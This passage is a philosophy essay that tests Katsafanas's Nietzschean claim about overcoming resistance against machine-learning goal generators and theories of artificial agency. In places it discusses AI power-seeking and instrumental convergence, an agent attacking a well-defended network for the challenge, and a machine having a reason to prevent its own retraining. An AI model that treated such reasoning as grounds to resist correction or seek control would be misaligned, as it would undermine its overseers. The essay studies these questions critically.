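Huddleston doubts that power is only overcoming resistance. He distinguishes overcoming resistance from two other things that people may want when they want power. One is capacities, the features that enable someone to function well in bringing about their goals. The other is what he calls dominance, which means being in a position, at least for a time, where one correctly feels that one has brought about one's goals. The gambler whose coin lands heads may feel this too, but mistakenly. Dominance in this sense need not involve control over anyone else, so a person alone at home who has just fixed a leaking tap has it.

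Huddleston thinks that in many areas of life people aim at dominance and put up with obstacles because they have no other way to achieve it. In other areas they care about having capacities, and are content to know they could overcome an obstacle if one arose. Someone might, for example, learn first aid and hope never to use it.

Huddleston uses a case he credits to Ken Gemes to separate the three senses of power. An omnipotent being who could bring about anything by wishing for it would never encounter resistance, so if power is the overcoming of resistance, this being would have no power at all. Huddleston takes this as a sign that the other two senses are needed to account for what people ordinarily mean by power. Katsafanas could fairly reply that he uses the word as a technical term, but then his claims about the will to power don't automatically apply to power in the ordinary sense.

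The same case helps distinguish between machine objectives. If a robot could reach every goal immediately and without fail, every goal would have zero learnability. Learnability is like overcoming in this respect, but it is a poor measure of overcoming because it gives the coin a high score.

Learning progress would also be zero, but for a different reason. It rewards changes in capacities, and an omnipotent agent has none left to gain. Huddleston defines striving for capacities as trying to develop or maintain them. The rule in CURIOUS serves both aims, because it gives more practice to skills that are improving and to skills that are fading. Of the objectives considered so far, learning progress most clearly concerns capacities.

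Plain reward for success comes closest to dominance, though without the feeling of dominance. The omnipotent robot would collect the full reward every time, however easy its goals were. If a generator received this reward too, it would pick the two-block tower. So in most of the systems that practise at the edge of their ability, the policy pursues something like dominance, while the generator selects for difficulty or progress. The engineers want the resulting capacities, and none of these parts has quite the aim that Katsafanas attributes to a person.

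### Empowerment and the search for control

Another objective in machine learning has a name that invites confusion with the will to power. Empowerment is an agent's measured influence over its own future inputs. One common version is

$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{P(a)} I(A; S')$$

where *A* is a sequence of actions, *S′* is what the agent's sensors register afterwards, and *I* is the mutual information between them, which is how much one can learn about *S′* by knowing *A*. The maximum is taken over all the ways in which the agent could distribute its choices. In a world without chance events, this comes to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes that the agent can bring about. A gripper stuck in a corner with two positions within reach has an empowerment of 1 bit. In the middle of the table, with eight positions within reach, it has 3 bits.

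Related methods train a program to learn skills with clearly different results. A second network uses where the program ends up to predict which skill it was using, and the program earns more reward when the skill is easy to predict.

Empowerment handles the coin correctly, because the robot's actions don't affect which side lands up. But it measures capacities rather than overcoming, so an outcome the robot can reach easily counts as much as one it can barely reach. A robot that maximised empowerment might work hard to get through a locked door to bring more positions within reach, but it would prefer to find the door open, whereas someone who enjoys picking locks would be disappointed.

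The power that worries AI safety researchers is also closer to capacities. They fear that AI systems with very different final goals would all find it useful to acquire resources, gain influence and avoid being shut down, because these things help with almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that many authors, including Bostrom, Carlsmith, and Turner and colleagues, have thought this argument needs few substantive assumptions about what the systems want. The paper agrees with Dmitri Gallow that a few constraints on what artificial agents may desire greatly reduce the number of goals that all of them would find useful. On his view, showing that such agents will seek power in a problematic sense requires further assumptions about their nature and motivations.

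The will to power in Katsafanas's sense is a substantive assumption about motivation, but it doesn't fill this gap. According to Katsafanas, people express the will to power when they pursue knowledge, make art, compete in sports or write novels, so the aim doesn't determine which of these ends an agent has. We would still need to know the agent's ends to say whether it needed resources or control.

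In many cases resources would even frustrate the aim of overcoming resistance. A chess player who could dictate her opponent's moves would win every game and have nothing to overcome. Suppose extra equipment raises a robot's success rate at a task from 0.5 to 1, and that it had failed because the task was difficult, not by chance. If we measure resistance by the failure rate, the robot's score (success rate times failure rate) falls from 0.25 to 0. An agent seeking resistance would have some motive to leave the equipment alone, whereas one seeking only success would take it.

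But resources can also make a new challenge possible. A climber needs money to get to the Himalayas, and the robot needs a sixth block before it can attempt a six-block tower. If the extra block raises the robot's success rate on that tower from 0 to 0.5, its score rises from 0 to 0.25. An agent with Katsafanas's aim may therefore seek resources for some projects and refuse them for others, and it has no general motive to accumulate them.

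The aim can still be harmful. Katsafanas accepts that lying and murdering are ways of willing power, and possibly quite good ones. An agent can also take on gaining control as its difficult task. If two computer networks contained nothing of use to the agent, the better defended one would still offer it more resistance to overcome.

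## Does an artificial agent's agency depend on this objective?

An agent would attack the better defended network for the challenge only if it aimed at the challenge. That aim is hard to establish in most learning systems, because one part selects tasks for their difficulty and another performs them. Katsafanas also claims that the aim is constitutive of action, not just one that people happen to have. He defines a constitutive aim as one that is present in every instance of an activity and is part of what makes it that activity. Engineers can remove the objective from a machine and see what it still does, whereas we can only argue about whether people would still act without the aim.

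### Whose aim is it?

A violinist who chooses a hard sonata also has to play it. PAIRED gives the choosing and the doing to different programs. The designer is rewarded when the protagonist struggles, while the protagonist is rewarded for succeeding, so we wouldn't attribute the designer's aim of creating difficulty to the protagonist.

Alice and Bob, the two programs that Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained, are even further from Katsafanas's account. An agent with the aim he describes seeks resistance to its own ends. Alice is instead rewarded for tasks that are easy to set but hard for Bob to complete.

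In Absolute Zero, one model is both the proposer and the solver, but sharing a network isn't enough to make them a single agent that seeks difficulty and then overcomes it. The violinist still likes difficulty while she plays, and she would be disappointed if someone swapped the sonata for an easy one. If the interpreter revealed the answer halfway through a problem, the solver would get its full reward with less work. Training might carry some preference for difficulty from one role to the other, since they share parameters, but nothing in the solver's reward encourages this.

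Putting the goal generator inside the agent doesn't make the policy share the generator's preferences either. Sigaud and colleagues define an autotelic agent only by where its goals come from, so their definition doesn't require those preferences to be shared. In CURIOUS, for example, the same program contains the selection rule and the policy, yet the policy gets the same reward for an easy goal as for a hard one.

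The best argument for attributing the aim to a machine attributes it to the whole system. People have aims that no single part of their brain has, and the same could be true of a robot. We then need to know what it takes for a system to have an aim.

### Is a training objective an aim?

Engineers routinely call learning programs agents. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium about philosophy and AI, notes that this usage is in tension with the philosophical one, because AI researchers often describe agents without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility. Wong (2025) complains that much of the literature assumes, without asking, that artificial systems can act. The essay *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* treats which training procedures produce agentic systems as an open question, and objects that calling every trained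 network an agent assumes the answer.

A system's aim may differ from what its reward measures. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes as one of the field's dogmas the idea that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising a reward.

A generator's aim could differ from what it is rewarded for. Suppose the red blocks are heavier than the others, so that nearly all goals of moderate difficulty involve a red block. A generator whose reward depends on difficulty may simply learn to propose goals with red blocks. After training, an engineer repaints the blocks so that the red ones are light. If the generator still proposes goals with red blocks, which are now easy, then training has given it a preference for red even though the reward was for difficulty.

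This kind of test is harder to run on people. Huddleston says it is hard to see what would make it true that an action aims at power, rather than at something else or nothing at all, since the aim needn't be conscious. For a machine, the reward formula suggests what to look for, and the engineer can then change the blocks to check.

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* offers a standard for such tests that draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In a minimal sense, a system has a goal if it reaches the same state in many different situations and maintains it when disturbed, so that attributing the goal helps us predict what the system does. A chess program meets this standard because we can often predict its moves by supposing that it wants to capture the queen, but a pocket calculator doesn't because it has no state that it continually seeks out.

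Suppose an engineer gives the block-stacking robot a better gripper, so that three-block towers become easy. If its generator works well, the robot will move on to four-block towers. With a worse gripper, it will go back to pairs. The difficulty of its goals stays roughly constant, so by Dung's standard the whole system does have moderate difficulty as a goal. The policy keeps the arm reaching the block, whether that is easy or hard. If the engineer puts a box in the way, a well-trained arm goes round it, and if the engineer takes the box away, the arm goes straight to the block.

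However, this standard is easy to meet. Dung accepts that even bacteria have goals in this sense, because they reliably avoid harmful substances. Katsafanas uses "aim" in a stronger sense, in which an agent's aims are part of what moves it to act.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets a higher bar by asking how a system came to behave as it does. He distinguishes goals from functions. The heart has the function of pumping blood, and it can do this well or badly, but it isn't an agent. He draws a similar line between two kinds of trained network. AlexNet is an image classifier, trained by comparing its label for each picture with the correct one. DQN is a program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Butlin argues that DQN is an agent and AlexNet isn't. On his account, two conditions are necessary and together sufficient for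 being an agent:

(i) the system has learned, at least in part, which outputs to give for which inputs, and

(ii) the process that shaped these responses is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning it uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function is to increase a specific kind of feedback over an episode.

AlexNet meets (i) but not (ii), because its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In an Atari game, a move that earns no points may lead to a position where points are available. DQN's training algorithm credits the earlier move for those points, so the program learns to make the move because of what it leads to.

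The policy of the block-stacking robot passes this test easily. It learns to open the gripper now because that makes a grasp possible later, and its goal is to succeed. The generators vary:

- Goal GAN's generator learns from labels that mark each goal as suitable or unsuitable. This is closer to AlexNet's training, so the generator has the function of proposing suitable goals but doesn't have a goal of its own.
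- CURIOUS keeps estimates of the arm's progress and picks goals by a fixed formula. Practising one skill may make another learnable later, but the formula takes no account of this, so it isn't sensitive to instrumental value.
- Alice learns through sequences of moves in which early ones make later ones possible. Alice therefore does have a goal, though it concerns the resistance that Bob meets.
- Absolute Zero's proposer writes a problem piece by piece, each piece becomes part of the input for the next, and the reward depends on the finished problem.

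Butlin denies that a language model is an agent if it has only learned to predict the next word, because its outputs don't affect its inputs during training. The further training in Absolute Zero supplies what was missing, so by his test the proposer probably does have a goal, which is to write problems that the same model will find hard. This goal comes closer to Katsafanas's aim than anything else on the list, but the proposer needn't meet any resistance in writing the problems. Butlin also says that his account isn't meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, so even the proposer may not have an aim of the kind Katsafanas attributes to people.

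### Does every action have the aim?

Even if we grant that a system with a difficulty-seeking generator, taken as a whole, has the aim, Katsafanas's definition still requires the aim to be present in everything the system does.

Many of the agent's attempts will be at goals of the wrong difficulty, but that isn't yet a counterexample, because an agent can aim for the right difficulty and usually miss, as an archer can with a target. Most of the goals that Goal GAN's robot practised on, for example, were outside the intended range.

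Some goals are a bigger problem because difficulty plays no part in why the robot has them. Examples are the random goals in CURIOUS and the old goals that Goal GAN brings back. Katsafanas could reply, as he does about small human actions, that pursuing such a goal is part of a larger undertaking that does aim at difficulty. This is fairly convincing for CURIOUS, which without the random attempts would fail to detect skills that have become worth practising. It is less convincing for Goal GAN's old goals, whose purpose is to keep the skills the robot already has.

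The reply doesn't apply to systems that draw every goal at random. These systems tend to learn more slowly, but they do learn. A robot whose goal came from a random number generator moves its arm towards the target just as purposefully as one whose goal came from CURIOUS.

Engineers can also train a robot with a goal generator that seeks difficulty, then switch the generator off and let a user type in the goals. If the user asks for the green block on the yellow one, the arm puts it there. If the engineers have also frozen the policy, the robot no longer learns, so difficult goals are no longer useful to it.

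Butlin considers whether systems frozen after training are still agents. He prefers to define agents as things that perform actions, and he counts an output as an action if learning of the right kind explains it. A frozen system can still be an agent on this definition, because its past learning explains its outputs. It would stop being an agent if agents were defined instead as things that can learn to behave in the right way. On Butlin's definition, a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does.

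The policy's history gives it a different aim from the one the Nietzschean account proposes. Training preserved the features of the policy that led to success at the goals it received, whatever the reason for choosing those goals. In the same way, a pianist whose teacher always assigned difficult pieces may have learned from them simply to play the right notes. Butlin's emphasis on history therefore does not support the argument that, even if the generator is off, the Nietzschean aim survives in the skills the generator shaped.

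Therefore, if what these robots do counts as action, the ones with a switched-off or random generator do not meet the requirement that every action have the aim.

### Does the aim make behaviour action?

Huddleston thinks we can say what an action is without mentioning any particular aim. He starts from cases few people would dispute. A massage chair doesn't act, and neither does a cloud when it rains. Someone falling down the stairs or digesting lunch isn't acting either. Cats and dogs act, but plants don't, even when they grow towards the sun. He then proposes Action-Minimalism, which defines an action as purposive behaviour aimed at some goal or other, where the goal guides the agent and the agent represents it to itself on some level.

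This is close to the technical idea of a goal-conditioned agent. Sigaud and colleagues define such an agent as one whose choice of action depends on its current goal as well as its history, wherever the goal comes from.

The two definitions aren't equivalent, because a goal code in a program may not be a goal that the program represents to itself. A lift stores the number of the floor someone has pressed and uses it to guide its motor, but hardly anyone would call its ascent an action. Fred Dretske, whose theory of agency Butlin builds on, offers a stricter account of representation. When a bird learns to eat red pellets, a state of its visual system comes to cause pecking because that state correlates with red pellets, and Dretske thinks this makes the state a representation. A lift fails this test because it has learned nothing. The robot learned to respond to its goal codes because doing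 so led to success, so it arguably passes.

Whether or not the robot passes, how it gets its goals doesn't affect whether it is acting. Two copies of the robot could have the same policy, the same arrangement of blocks and the same goal of putting the green block on the yellow one. The first copy got this goal from a generator that chose it because the arm manages it half the time, and the second got it at random. Their policies perform the same calculations, and their arms make the same movements. If selection for difficulty made the behaviour action, only the first copy would be acting.

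Identical movements don't have to be identical actions. A wink can look exactly like a blink, but only the wink is an action, because it has a purpose, such as sharing a joke. The two robots don't differ in this way, since both move in order to put green on yellow and the goal guides them equally.

Huddleston lists complex computers as borderline cases, along with companies and people absent-mindedly twirling pencils, and a borderline case can't refute a theory on its own. But this argument doesn't depend on the robots being agents, because any reason to say that the difficulty-seeking robot acts is an equally good reason to say that the random one does.

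Even if every machine did seek difficulty, it wouldn't follow that seeking difficulty made its behaviour action. Huddleston argues that constitutivists confuse these two claims. As he reconstructs their reasoning, it runs:

1. All actions have some inescapable feature beyond what Action-Minimalism mentions, namely a particular aim.
2. If a feature of action is inescapable, it is constitutive of action.
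3. So this aim is constitutive of action.

He calls step 2 a hidden premise and gives examples against it. One is that, as far as we know, every species with kidneys also has a heart. There may be a good biological explanation for this, but an animal still counts as a creature with kidneys because of its kidneys, not its heart.

A constitutivist could answer that the connection between animals' hearts and kidneys is only empirical, whereas the connection between action and its aim is conceptual. Huddleston doubts that Katsafanas can say this, because Katsafanas bases his theory on human psychology. Huddleston also thinks that step 2 fails even for conceptual connections. Every triangle necessarily has three, four or five sides, but that isn't what makes it a triangle. Squares have this feature too, so one might require a constitutive feature of triangles to belong to all triangles and nothing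 else. Huddleston's counterexample is the property of being both identical to oneself and a closed, three-sided figure. All triangles have this property and nothing else does, but being identical to oneself isn't part of what makes something a triangle.

The same mistake would be easy to make about machines. If a law required every robot to have a generator that selects difficult goals, all robot behaviour would have the aim, and nobody could legally build a robot without it. But passing or repealing the law wouldn't change whether the robots' movements were actions.

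The aim isn't constitutive of something narrower either, such as open-ended learning, though it makes success more likely. In the stronger sense that engineers usually care about, an open-ended system has to keep getting new goals that it can learn from. A system could meet this requirement without aiming to, because a good teacher might always supply the right goals, or the environment might happen to get harder at the right pace.

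Recent accounts of artificial agency don't require resistance either. Dung assesses agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the world without someone else's help, planning, and acting for reasons. A goal generator may matter for autonomy, because Dung thinks a highly autonomous system can develop new goals that its designer didn't intentionally give it. He gives the example of cats, which acquire new preferences over their lives. Switching off the generator would make the robot less autonomous but wouldn't change how it rates on the other four dimensions. The new goals also don't have to be difficult. A cat might, for example, come to prefer sleeping on the radiator, which takes little effort.

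*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes a different essential property of agency, the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently. A policy that only maps situations to movements might lack this ability even if its goals were hard, while a planning program could have it and pursue only easy goals.

Because these accounts disagree about which machines are agents, their agreement about resistance carries some weight, but not a great deal, since they mostly look for features that humans could share with simple machines and animals. The most demanding of Dung's dimensions is acting for reasons, which he thinks may require an ability to reflect on one's reasons and approve or reject them. That ability is much closer to Katsafanas's other aim, agential activity, than to the will to power, so it gives little support to the idea that resistance matters only for more sophisticated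 agents.

### What would count as a drive in a machine?

Katsafanas can accept most of this. In his considered view, the aim of overcoming resistance is constitutive only of action motivated by a drive. If the robots have no drives, they aren't counterexamples, and he never claimed that their agency depended on seeking resistance. The comparison with AI then depends on whether a machine could have a drive.

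A drive aims at an activity and keeps looking for new objects, so the policy's reward, which depends on a result, is a poor match. Once the green block is on the yellow one, the robot has achieved the result its reward measures. A robot that recharges when its battery runs low has a need that subsides and returns, as drives do, but this is like hunger on Freud's account, where the aim is to remove the need.

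AI researchers call the motives that lead a system to keep exploring "intrinsic motivations". Sigaud and colleagues report that the literature distinguishes these from extrinsic motivations, such as hunger and sex. Extrinsic motivations respond to the state of the body and help an animal get material resources, while intrinsic motivations respond to gains in information and help it acquire knowledge and skills for later use. Katsafanas's distinction doesn't match this one, because his standard example of a drive is the sex drive, which these researchers class as extrinsic.

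A goal generator that follows learning progress is an example of intrinsic motivation, and it resembles a drive in some ways. It keeps setting goals after the robot reaches one. It stops choosing a skill once the robot has mastered it and returns to that skill if the robot gets worse. We might describe the generator's characteristic activity as learning, with stacking and pushing as occasions to learn, which would make it a rough counterpart of curiosity.

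Katsafanas starts with drives towards particular activities, none of which has to be about difficulty, and argues that anyone moved by them will end up seeking resistance. In the AI systems, by contrast, an engineer writes the preference for learnable goals directly into the program, which makes it closer to the separate, second-order desire for resistance that Reginster describes. To support Katsafanas, a machine would need to have a drive with no mention of difficulty in its reward and start seeking difficulty anyway.

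Suppose an engineer gives the robot a reward for every second it spends stacking, whatever it stacks and however the stack turns out. The reward is for an activity that no finished tower completes. But the robot could collect the full reward by stacking the same two blocks forever, like the violinist who plays her old sonata every evening.

Katsafanas would say that the robot doesn't yet have a drive, because it isn't looking for new objects. The engineer could therefore make the reward fade for blocks that the robot has already stacked. The robot would then have to keep finding new blocks, but a thousand equally easy blocks in different colours would do. Katsafanas might reply that a new colour doesn't make a block new in any way that matters to stacking. So the engineer supplies new shapes instead and stops rewarding new colours. At first the robot drops a lot of cones and meets plenty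 of resistance. If it becomes good enough to stack any shape on the first try, it will keep looking for new shapes but meet hardly any resistance. As long as the reward is the same for easy and hard shapes, the robot has no reason to prefer the hard ones.

Nietzsche's remark that living things seek to discharge their strength suggests another reward, for the force the robot exerts. Since it can't exert much force on something that gives way, this robot really would seek resistance. But the simplest way to earn the reward would be to push against the wall forever. To get it to overcome resistance as well, the engineer would have to reward it for moving things that are hard to move, which would put difficulty back into the reward formula.

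Engineers have used learning systems to select goals at the edge of ability, but they built none of them to have a drive of this kind, so the robots in these examples are only thought experiments. Human drives may also have features that a reward formula leaves out. Still, the examples make it doubtful that resistance-seeking follows from having a motive that aims at an activity and keeps looking for new objects. Katsafanas could make it follow by including the search for resistance in the definition of a drive. He would then face the problem he raises about driving and the traffic laws, where the conclusion follows from a definition only because the theorist put it there.

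## Would such an aim give an agent reasons to act?

If an engineer built a machine that had a drive and aimed at overcoming resistance, Katsafanas would have to say that it had reasons to seek difficult goals, because under his principle Success, having an aim gives an agent a reason to pursue it. Critics doubt that this inference from aims to reasons holds even for people.

### Could someone decline to be an agent?

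The best-known objection comes from the philosopher David Enoch. Katsafanas introduces it with two people who seem to be playing chess but move their rooks diagonally. When told that this breaks the rules, they answer that they are playing a different game, "shmess", and that the rules of chess give them no reason to stop.

Enoch thinks people could say the same about action. Someone who doesn't care about the aim that all actions supposedly have could say they'll perform "shmactions" instead, which lack the aim but are otherwise like actions. This person would be a "shmagent". To show that shmagents are missing something, a constitutivist has to give them a reason to be agents, and that reason can't come from an aim they don't have.

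Katsafanas replies that nobody can take up this option. By "action" he means any intentional activity, so an intentional activity that isn't an action is a contradiction. Even deciding to become a shmagent would be an action with the aim. Robertson is not fully convinced, because whether decisions are actions is contentious, and because a decision may have a feature that the resulting behaviour lacks. For example, a person might stably approve of deciding to do something without stably approving of doing it.

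Katsafanas also concedes that the objection succeeds against constitutivists who defend a thin notion of action and then derive norms from a richer one. People can avoid the richer kind of action and still act intentionally. This causes trouble for his own theory, since he ties the aim of overcoming resistance to actions motivated by drives. A being that acted intentionally without drives would be a shmagent, and he accepts that such beings are possible. But people can't choose to become one if drives motivate everything they do.

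An engineer, however, can decide whether to build an agent or a shmagent. She may prefer a robot whose goal generator seeks difficulty to one that draws its goals at random, because the first learns faster. That reason comes from her aims, not the robot's. The aim of seeking difficulty may be inescapable for the robot, which can't rewrite its own generator, but it has no authority over the engineer.

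### From having an aim to having a reason

Enoch later argued that inescapability adds nothing, because inferring "you should do this" from "you inescapably do this" is no better than inferring it from "you actually do this". Katsafanas answers that he starts from what people inescapably *aim* at. An actor who has to trip on stage can do it well or badly, whereas a man who trips on the pavement hasn't met or missed any standard. An alcoholic who aims at another drink likewise has a reason to take one, though his other aims may outweigh it. On this view, every aim gives a reason, and inescapability only ensures that everyone has this particular aim.

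Huddleston objects that Katsafanas still derives an "ought" from an "is", because having an aim is a descriptive fact. Robertson suggests that the ambiguity of "success" makes this harder to notice. The word can mean just that someone achieved an aim, or that what they did was good. Katsafanas's own example of terrorism shows the difference. A terrorist who kills as many people as he intended has succeeded in the first sense, but it doesn't follow that his action was good or that anything counted in favour of planting the bomb.

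Katsafanas considers two weaker principles that would avoid giving the terrorist such a reason:

- An aim gives someone a reason only if they already have a reason to engage in the activity.
- Rationality requires people either to take the means to their ends or to give up those ends.

The first would require him to find a reason for acting at all. He replies that asking for one is very odd, since the person asking has no alternative to acting. The second seems harmless to him. The terrorist can satisfy it by giving up terrorism, but nobody can give up action, so everyone would have to pursue action's aim.

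This defence of the second principle depends on the aim being permanent. The principle would count against keeping the aim and neglecting it, but not against losing it. A person who can't lose the aim can comply only by pursuing it. A robot could also comply if an engineer removed its preference for difficulty, because it would then no longer have the aim.

### Which comes first, the aim or the standard?

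Success states that an aim and a standard go together, but Huddleston points out that it doesn't settle which explains the other. A constitutivist needs the aim to explain the standard, because constitutivists try to ground norms in what agents aim at. In chess, the standard seems to explain the aim. The rules define winning as checkmate, and people count as playing because they adopt that goal. Without the rules, nobody could form the aim of checkmating an opponent.

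If standards come first in action too, constitutivists haven't explained where norms come from. Realists think that some norms hold regardless of what anyone aims at. They could agree that all agents share an aim and add that agents have it because of such a norm.

Learning systems resemble chess in this respect. An engineer usually writes the reward formula first, and training then shapes the program to score well by it. But she wrote the formula for a purpose, so this standard does come from an aim, though it is hers and not the program's. The program's own standard can also differ from the engineer's. In the earlier example, the generator that kept proposing goals with red blocks after those goals had become easy failed by the engineer's standard but succeeded by its own. If the generator were an agent, Success would give it a reason to propose goals with red blocks but no reason to propose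 hard goals. The engineer would call its preference a fault in the training, but the standard behind that judgment wouldn't come from the generator's aim.

### A drug that changes what people aim at

Huddleston imagines powerful economists who are convinced they understand the human good. They spray a brain-altering potion into the atmosphere, and from then on everyone tries to maximise the satisfaction of their own preferences in everything they do, at the expense of striving for power. People can no longer strive for anything else, so satisfying their preferences as fully as possible has become their inescapable aim.

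People would succeed or fail at different things by the new standard. Huddleston grants this but denies that the economists have changed what people have most reason to do. A constitutivist might agree with him and say that maximising satisfaction still isn't the real aim of action. Huddleston suspects that such a constitutivist is relying on a view about what people *should* aim at, which would mean that norms don't come from aims.

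Katsafanas can accept much of this, since he already allows that people without drives would be subject to different norms. He also claims only that the aim provides pro tanto reasons, so he needn't say that the potion determines what anyone should do overall. But he must say that the economists abolished one set of reasons and created another just by spraying the potion.

A designer does something similar when she trains a system on an objective she wrote. If the system is an agent, and training gives it the aim she intended, she decides what reasons it has. For example, if she changed the reward for Absolute Zero's proposer so that it rose with the solver's success rate, the proposer would gain a reason to write easy problems and lose its reason to write hard ones. She could also give a robot a reason to push against a wall forever. Because she can create these reasons so easily, they can't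 show that the objective was worth pursuing, or that anyone should let the system pursue it.

Success also has the awkward result that agents can have reasons to resist changes to their aims. Before the spraying, people who aimed at power had a reason to stop the economists, since the potion would leave them striving for less of it. Afterwards, they would have a reason to refuse an antidote if taking it would lower their satisfaction. A machine that could foresee its own retraining would likewise have a pro tanto reason to prevent the change. This doesn't give the engineer a reason to leave the machine alone, because she doesn't share its aim.

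Ferrero finds the dependence on psychology too parochial for an ethical theory, because Katsafanas can't say how people should treat agents who reflect and reason as they do but lack the will to power. Ferrero doesn't mention machines, but a reasoning system without drives would be such an agent.

### Is anyone committed to as much resistance as possible?

On Katsafanas's account, almost anything people do satisfies the aim to some extent, even watching a sitcom. So even if the aim gives them a reason to meet some resistance, he still has to explain why they should meet more. He raises the same problem for Velleman's and Korsgaard's theories, which he thinks commit agents to some self-understanding or unity but not to a high degree of it.

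Silk reconstructs his answer in five steps:

1. In performing any action, one aims at endorsing it given full information about how it came about.
2. The will to power is among the causes of every action.
3. So, merely by acting, one becomes committed to approving of the will to power.
4. If one approves of an aim, one can't justifiably decline to fulfil it maximally.
5. So, in acting, one is committed to maximal power.

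Step 1 restates the aim of agential activity, and step 2 depends on the doubtful claim that drives motivate everything people do. Silk grants both for the sake of argument and finds several problems in what follows.

Step 3 assumes that people who endorse an action must endorse its causes. Nietzsche gives a reason to question this. He admires people who affirm life so fully that they want every moment of it to return. Such a person might affirm an action that came from *ressentiment*, the festering resentment of the powerless, and still reject the *ressentiment*. Similarly, a donor who learns that vanity prompted her gift may be glad she gave the money but wish she were less vain.

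The step also replaces one description of an aim with another. Silk imagines that he aims to help the neediest person in the world, who turns out to be Bert, his arch enemy. It doesn't follow that he aims to help Bert. Similarly, someone can aim to endorse whatever caused her action without aiming to endorse the will to power, which she may never have heard of. Katsafanas often speaks of commitments where he could speak of aims, and this makes the inference look better because a person who has promised to help whoever is neediest does seem committed to helping Bert.

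But people can fail to meet a commitment. Ferrero is thinking of a pessimist who disapproves of endless striving. Such a person could regard himself as stuck with the will to power and deny that its standard binds him.

Step 4 is the weakest. Silk observes that someone can reasonably endorse making money without endorsing making as much as possible. Katsafanas gives a very similar example when he criticises Velleman, saying that he himself can aim to know about quantum physics and be content with popular accounts. Approval doesn't seem to make the difference Katsafanas needs, because someone who reads popular physics may approve of the aim wholeheartedly.

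Silk also offers constitutivists some help. The makers of a horror film aim to make it scary, and the scarier the better, but they needn't aim for the maximum. On this model, Katsafanas would need only the claim that more resistance is better. But not every aim that comes in degrees works this way. A runner may want a hard race without thinking that a harder one would always be better. The labelling rule in Goal GAN likewise counts all goals within a wide range of difficulty as equally suitable. Whether or not the program has an aim, the rule shows that one can coherently look for difficulty without preferring more of it.

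Katsafanas also argues from the number of reasons rather than their strength. He compares a habit of loafing in front of the television with a habit of working on a difficult philosophical problem. On any one evening he may have most reason to rest, but the will to power gives him a reason to work every evening, while his other motives favour loafing only on some evenings. Suppose that over ten evenings he has ten power-based reasons to work and, because he is tired, six reasons to watch television. If all these reasons have equal weight, he has more reason to work.

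Robertson replies that watching television also manifests some power, by Katsafanas's own low standard. Each evening of television therefore also has a power-based reason in its favour, so the ten reasons for working no longer give work an advantage. Katsafanas could restore the advantage by giving more weight to reasons that involve more resistance, but whether more resistance means more reason is the point in dispute. Robertson also objects to the assumption that the reasons have equal weight, since a reason to help someone in desperate need is surely stronger than a reason to carry on with a game of chess.

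According to Katsafanas, people who systematically neglect the will to power are ignoring reasons. Silk answers that someone who does what she has most reason to do hasn't ignored the weaker reasons against it.

In machine learning, the algorithm often does push a score as high as it can. If the formula gives a higher reward for harder problems, training will favour them, and no argument like Silk's five steps is needed. But this only describes how the algorithm changes the program. It doesn't show that the program, if it were an agent, would be making a mistake by settling for less.

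### What could count as approval in a machine?

Katsafanas's argument depends on stable approval, so it can apply to a machine only if the machine has something that plays the same role. Many learning systems estimate how much reward an action will lead to, but a high estimate isn't approval in his sense. The block-stacking robot has no information about why it favours one goal over another, so we can't ask whether it would still favour that goal if it knew.

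A language model is a better candidate, because researchers can tell it how they trained it. They might show Absolute Zero's proposer its reward formula, explain that the formula is why it writes hard problems, and then let it choose what to write without further reward. If it kept choosing hard problems and said it accepted the explanation, its behaviour would at least resemble stable approval.

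The result would be hard to interpret. The model might produce approving sentences because people write such sentences, or because its training favoured agreeable answers. Researchers could vary the wording, give the model false explanations as a control, and check whether its later choices matched its answers. Even consistent answers would leave the problem raised by the man whose values come from a preacher. Training could instil both a preference for difficulty and approval of that preference, and the approval would then be stable only because the same process had produced both.

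A machine might also fail to approve of its appetite for challenges. It could conclude, as Ferrero's pessimist does, that it was simply stuck with it. But engineers could remove the appetite, a remedy the human pessimist lacks.

This possibility also matters for Katsafanas's claim that people should give up any value that conflicts with the will to power. As Ferrero explains, the will to power takes priority because people cannot escape or alter it, whereas they can revise their other values. An engineer can alter a machine's preference for difficulty as easily as anything else in it, and perhaps more easily than values it learned from millions of pages of text. So even if Katsafanas is right about people, his argument gives the aim no priority over a machine's other values.

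### Serial killing and chicken wings

The aim's priority matters because bad or trivial activities can offer a lot of resistance. Huddleston describes someone who plans a series of killings and makes them harder for the challenge, by choosing victims who fight back and places with more bystanders. He also describes a contest to eat as many hot chicken wings as possible in a short time. The contest offers more resistance than an equally long video call with an old friend, but few people would think this makes it the better choice.

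Katsafanas replies that other values, such as the value most people place on human life, usually outweigh the reason the will to power provides for such things. Huddleston asks where these other values get their force. If the important cases depend on them, Katsafanas has explained only part of what people have reason to do, and not the most important part.

Katsafanas can't remain neutral about other sources of reasons, because he needs them to avoid recommending murder. Otherwise, his theory could reasonably explain only one source. He says a little about where the others come from. In passages that Robertson discusses, he holds that values arise only through valuing, and that people acquire most of them from their culture. People who value human life would then have a reason not to murder.

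That leaves out the people who most need restraining. Silk borrows the philosopher Susan Wolf's example of JoJo, who wholeheartedly endorses the values of his father, a sadistic dictator. Robertson imagines Fred, a serial killer who cares about little except killing and does it successfully for years. JoJo and Fred seem to have both kinds of reason for what they do, since it is difficult and they value it.

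Katsafanas thinks we should judge activities over the long run, so he might say that Fred will probably go to prison and find fewer challenges there. Robertson answers that Fred's reasons would then depend on his chances of getting caught, and that a killer would meet plenty of resistance in prison. Since Nietzsche criticized ordinary morality, Katsafanas could also accept the result, but he is reluctant to condone such conduct.

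His account also has a technical problem. As Silk reports, he lets other values provide reasons only if they don't conflict with the will to power, and a value conflicts if it favours actions that the will to power counts against. Suppose that the will to power gives someone a reason to put her hand in a fire, while her value of self-preservation gives her a reason not to. Self-preservation then conflicts with the will to power, so it provides no reason, and nothing is left to outweigh the reason for burning her hand. The value of human life would face the same problem whenever committing a murder meant overcoming resistance.

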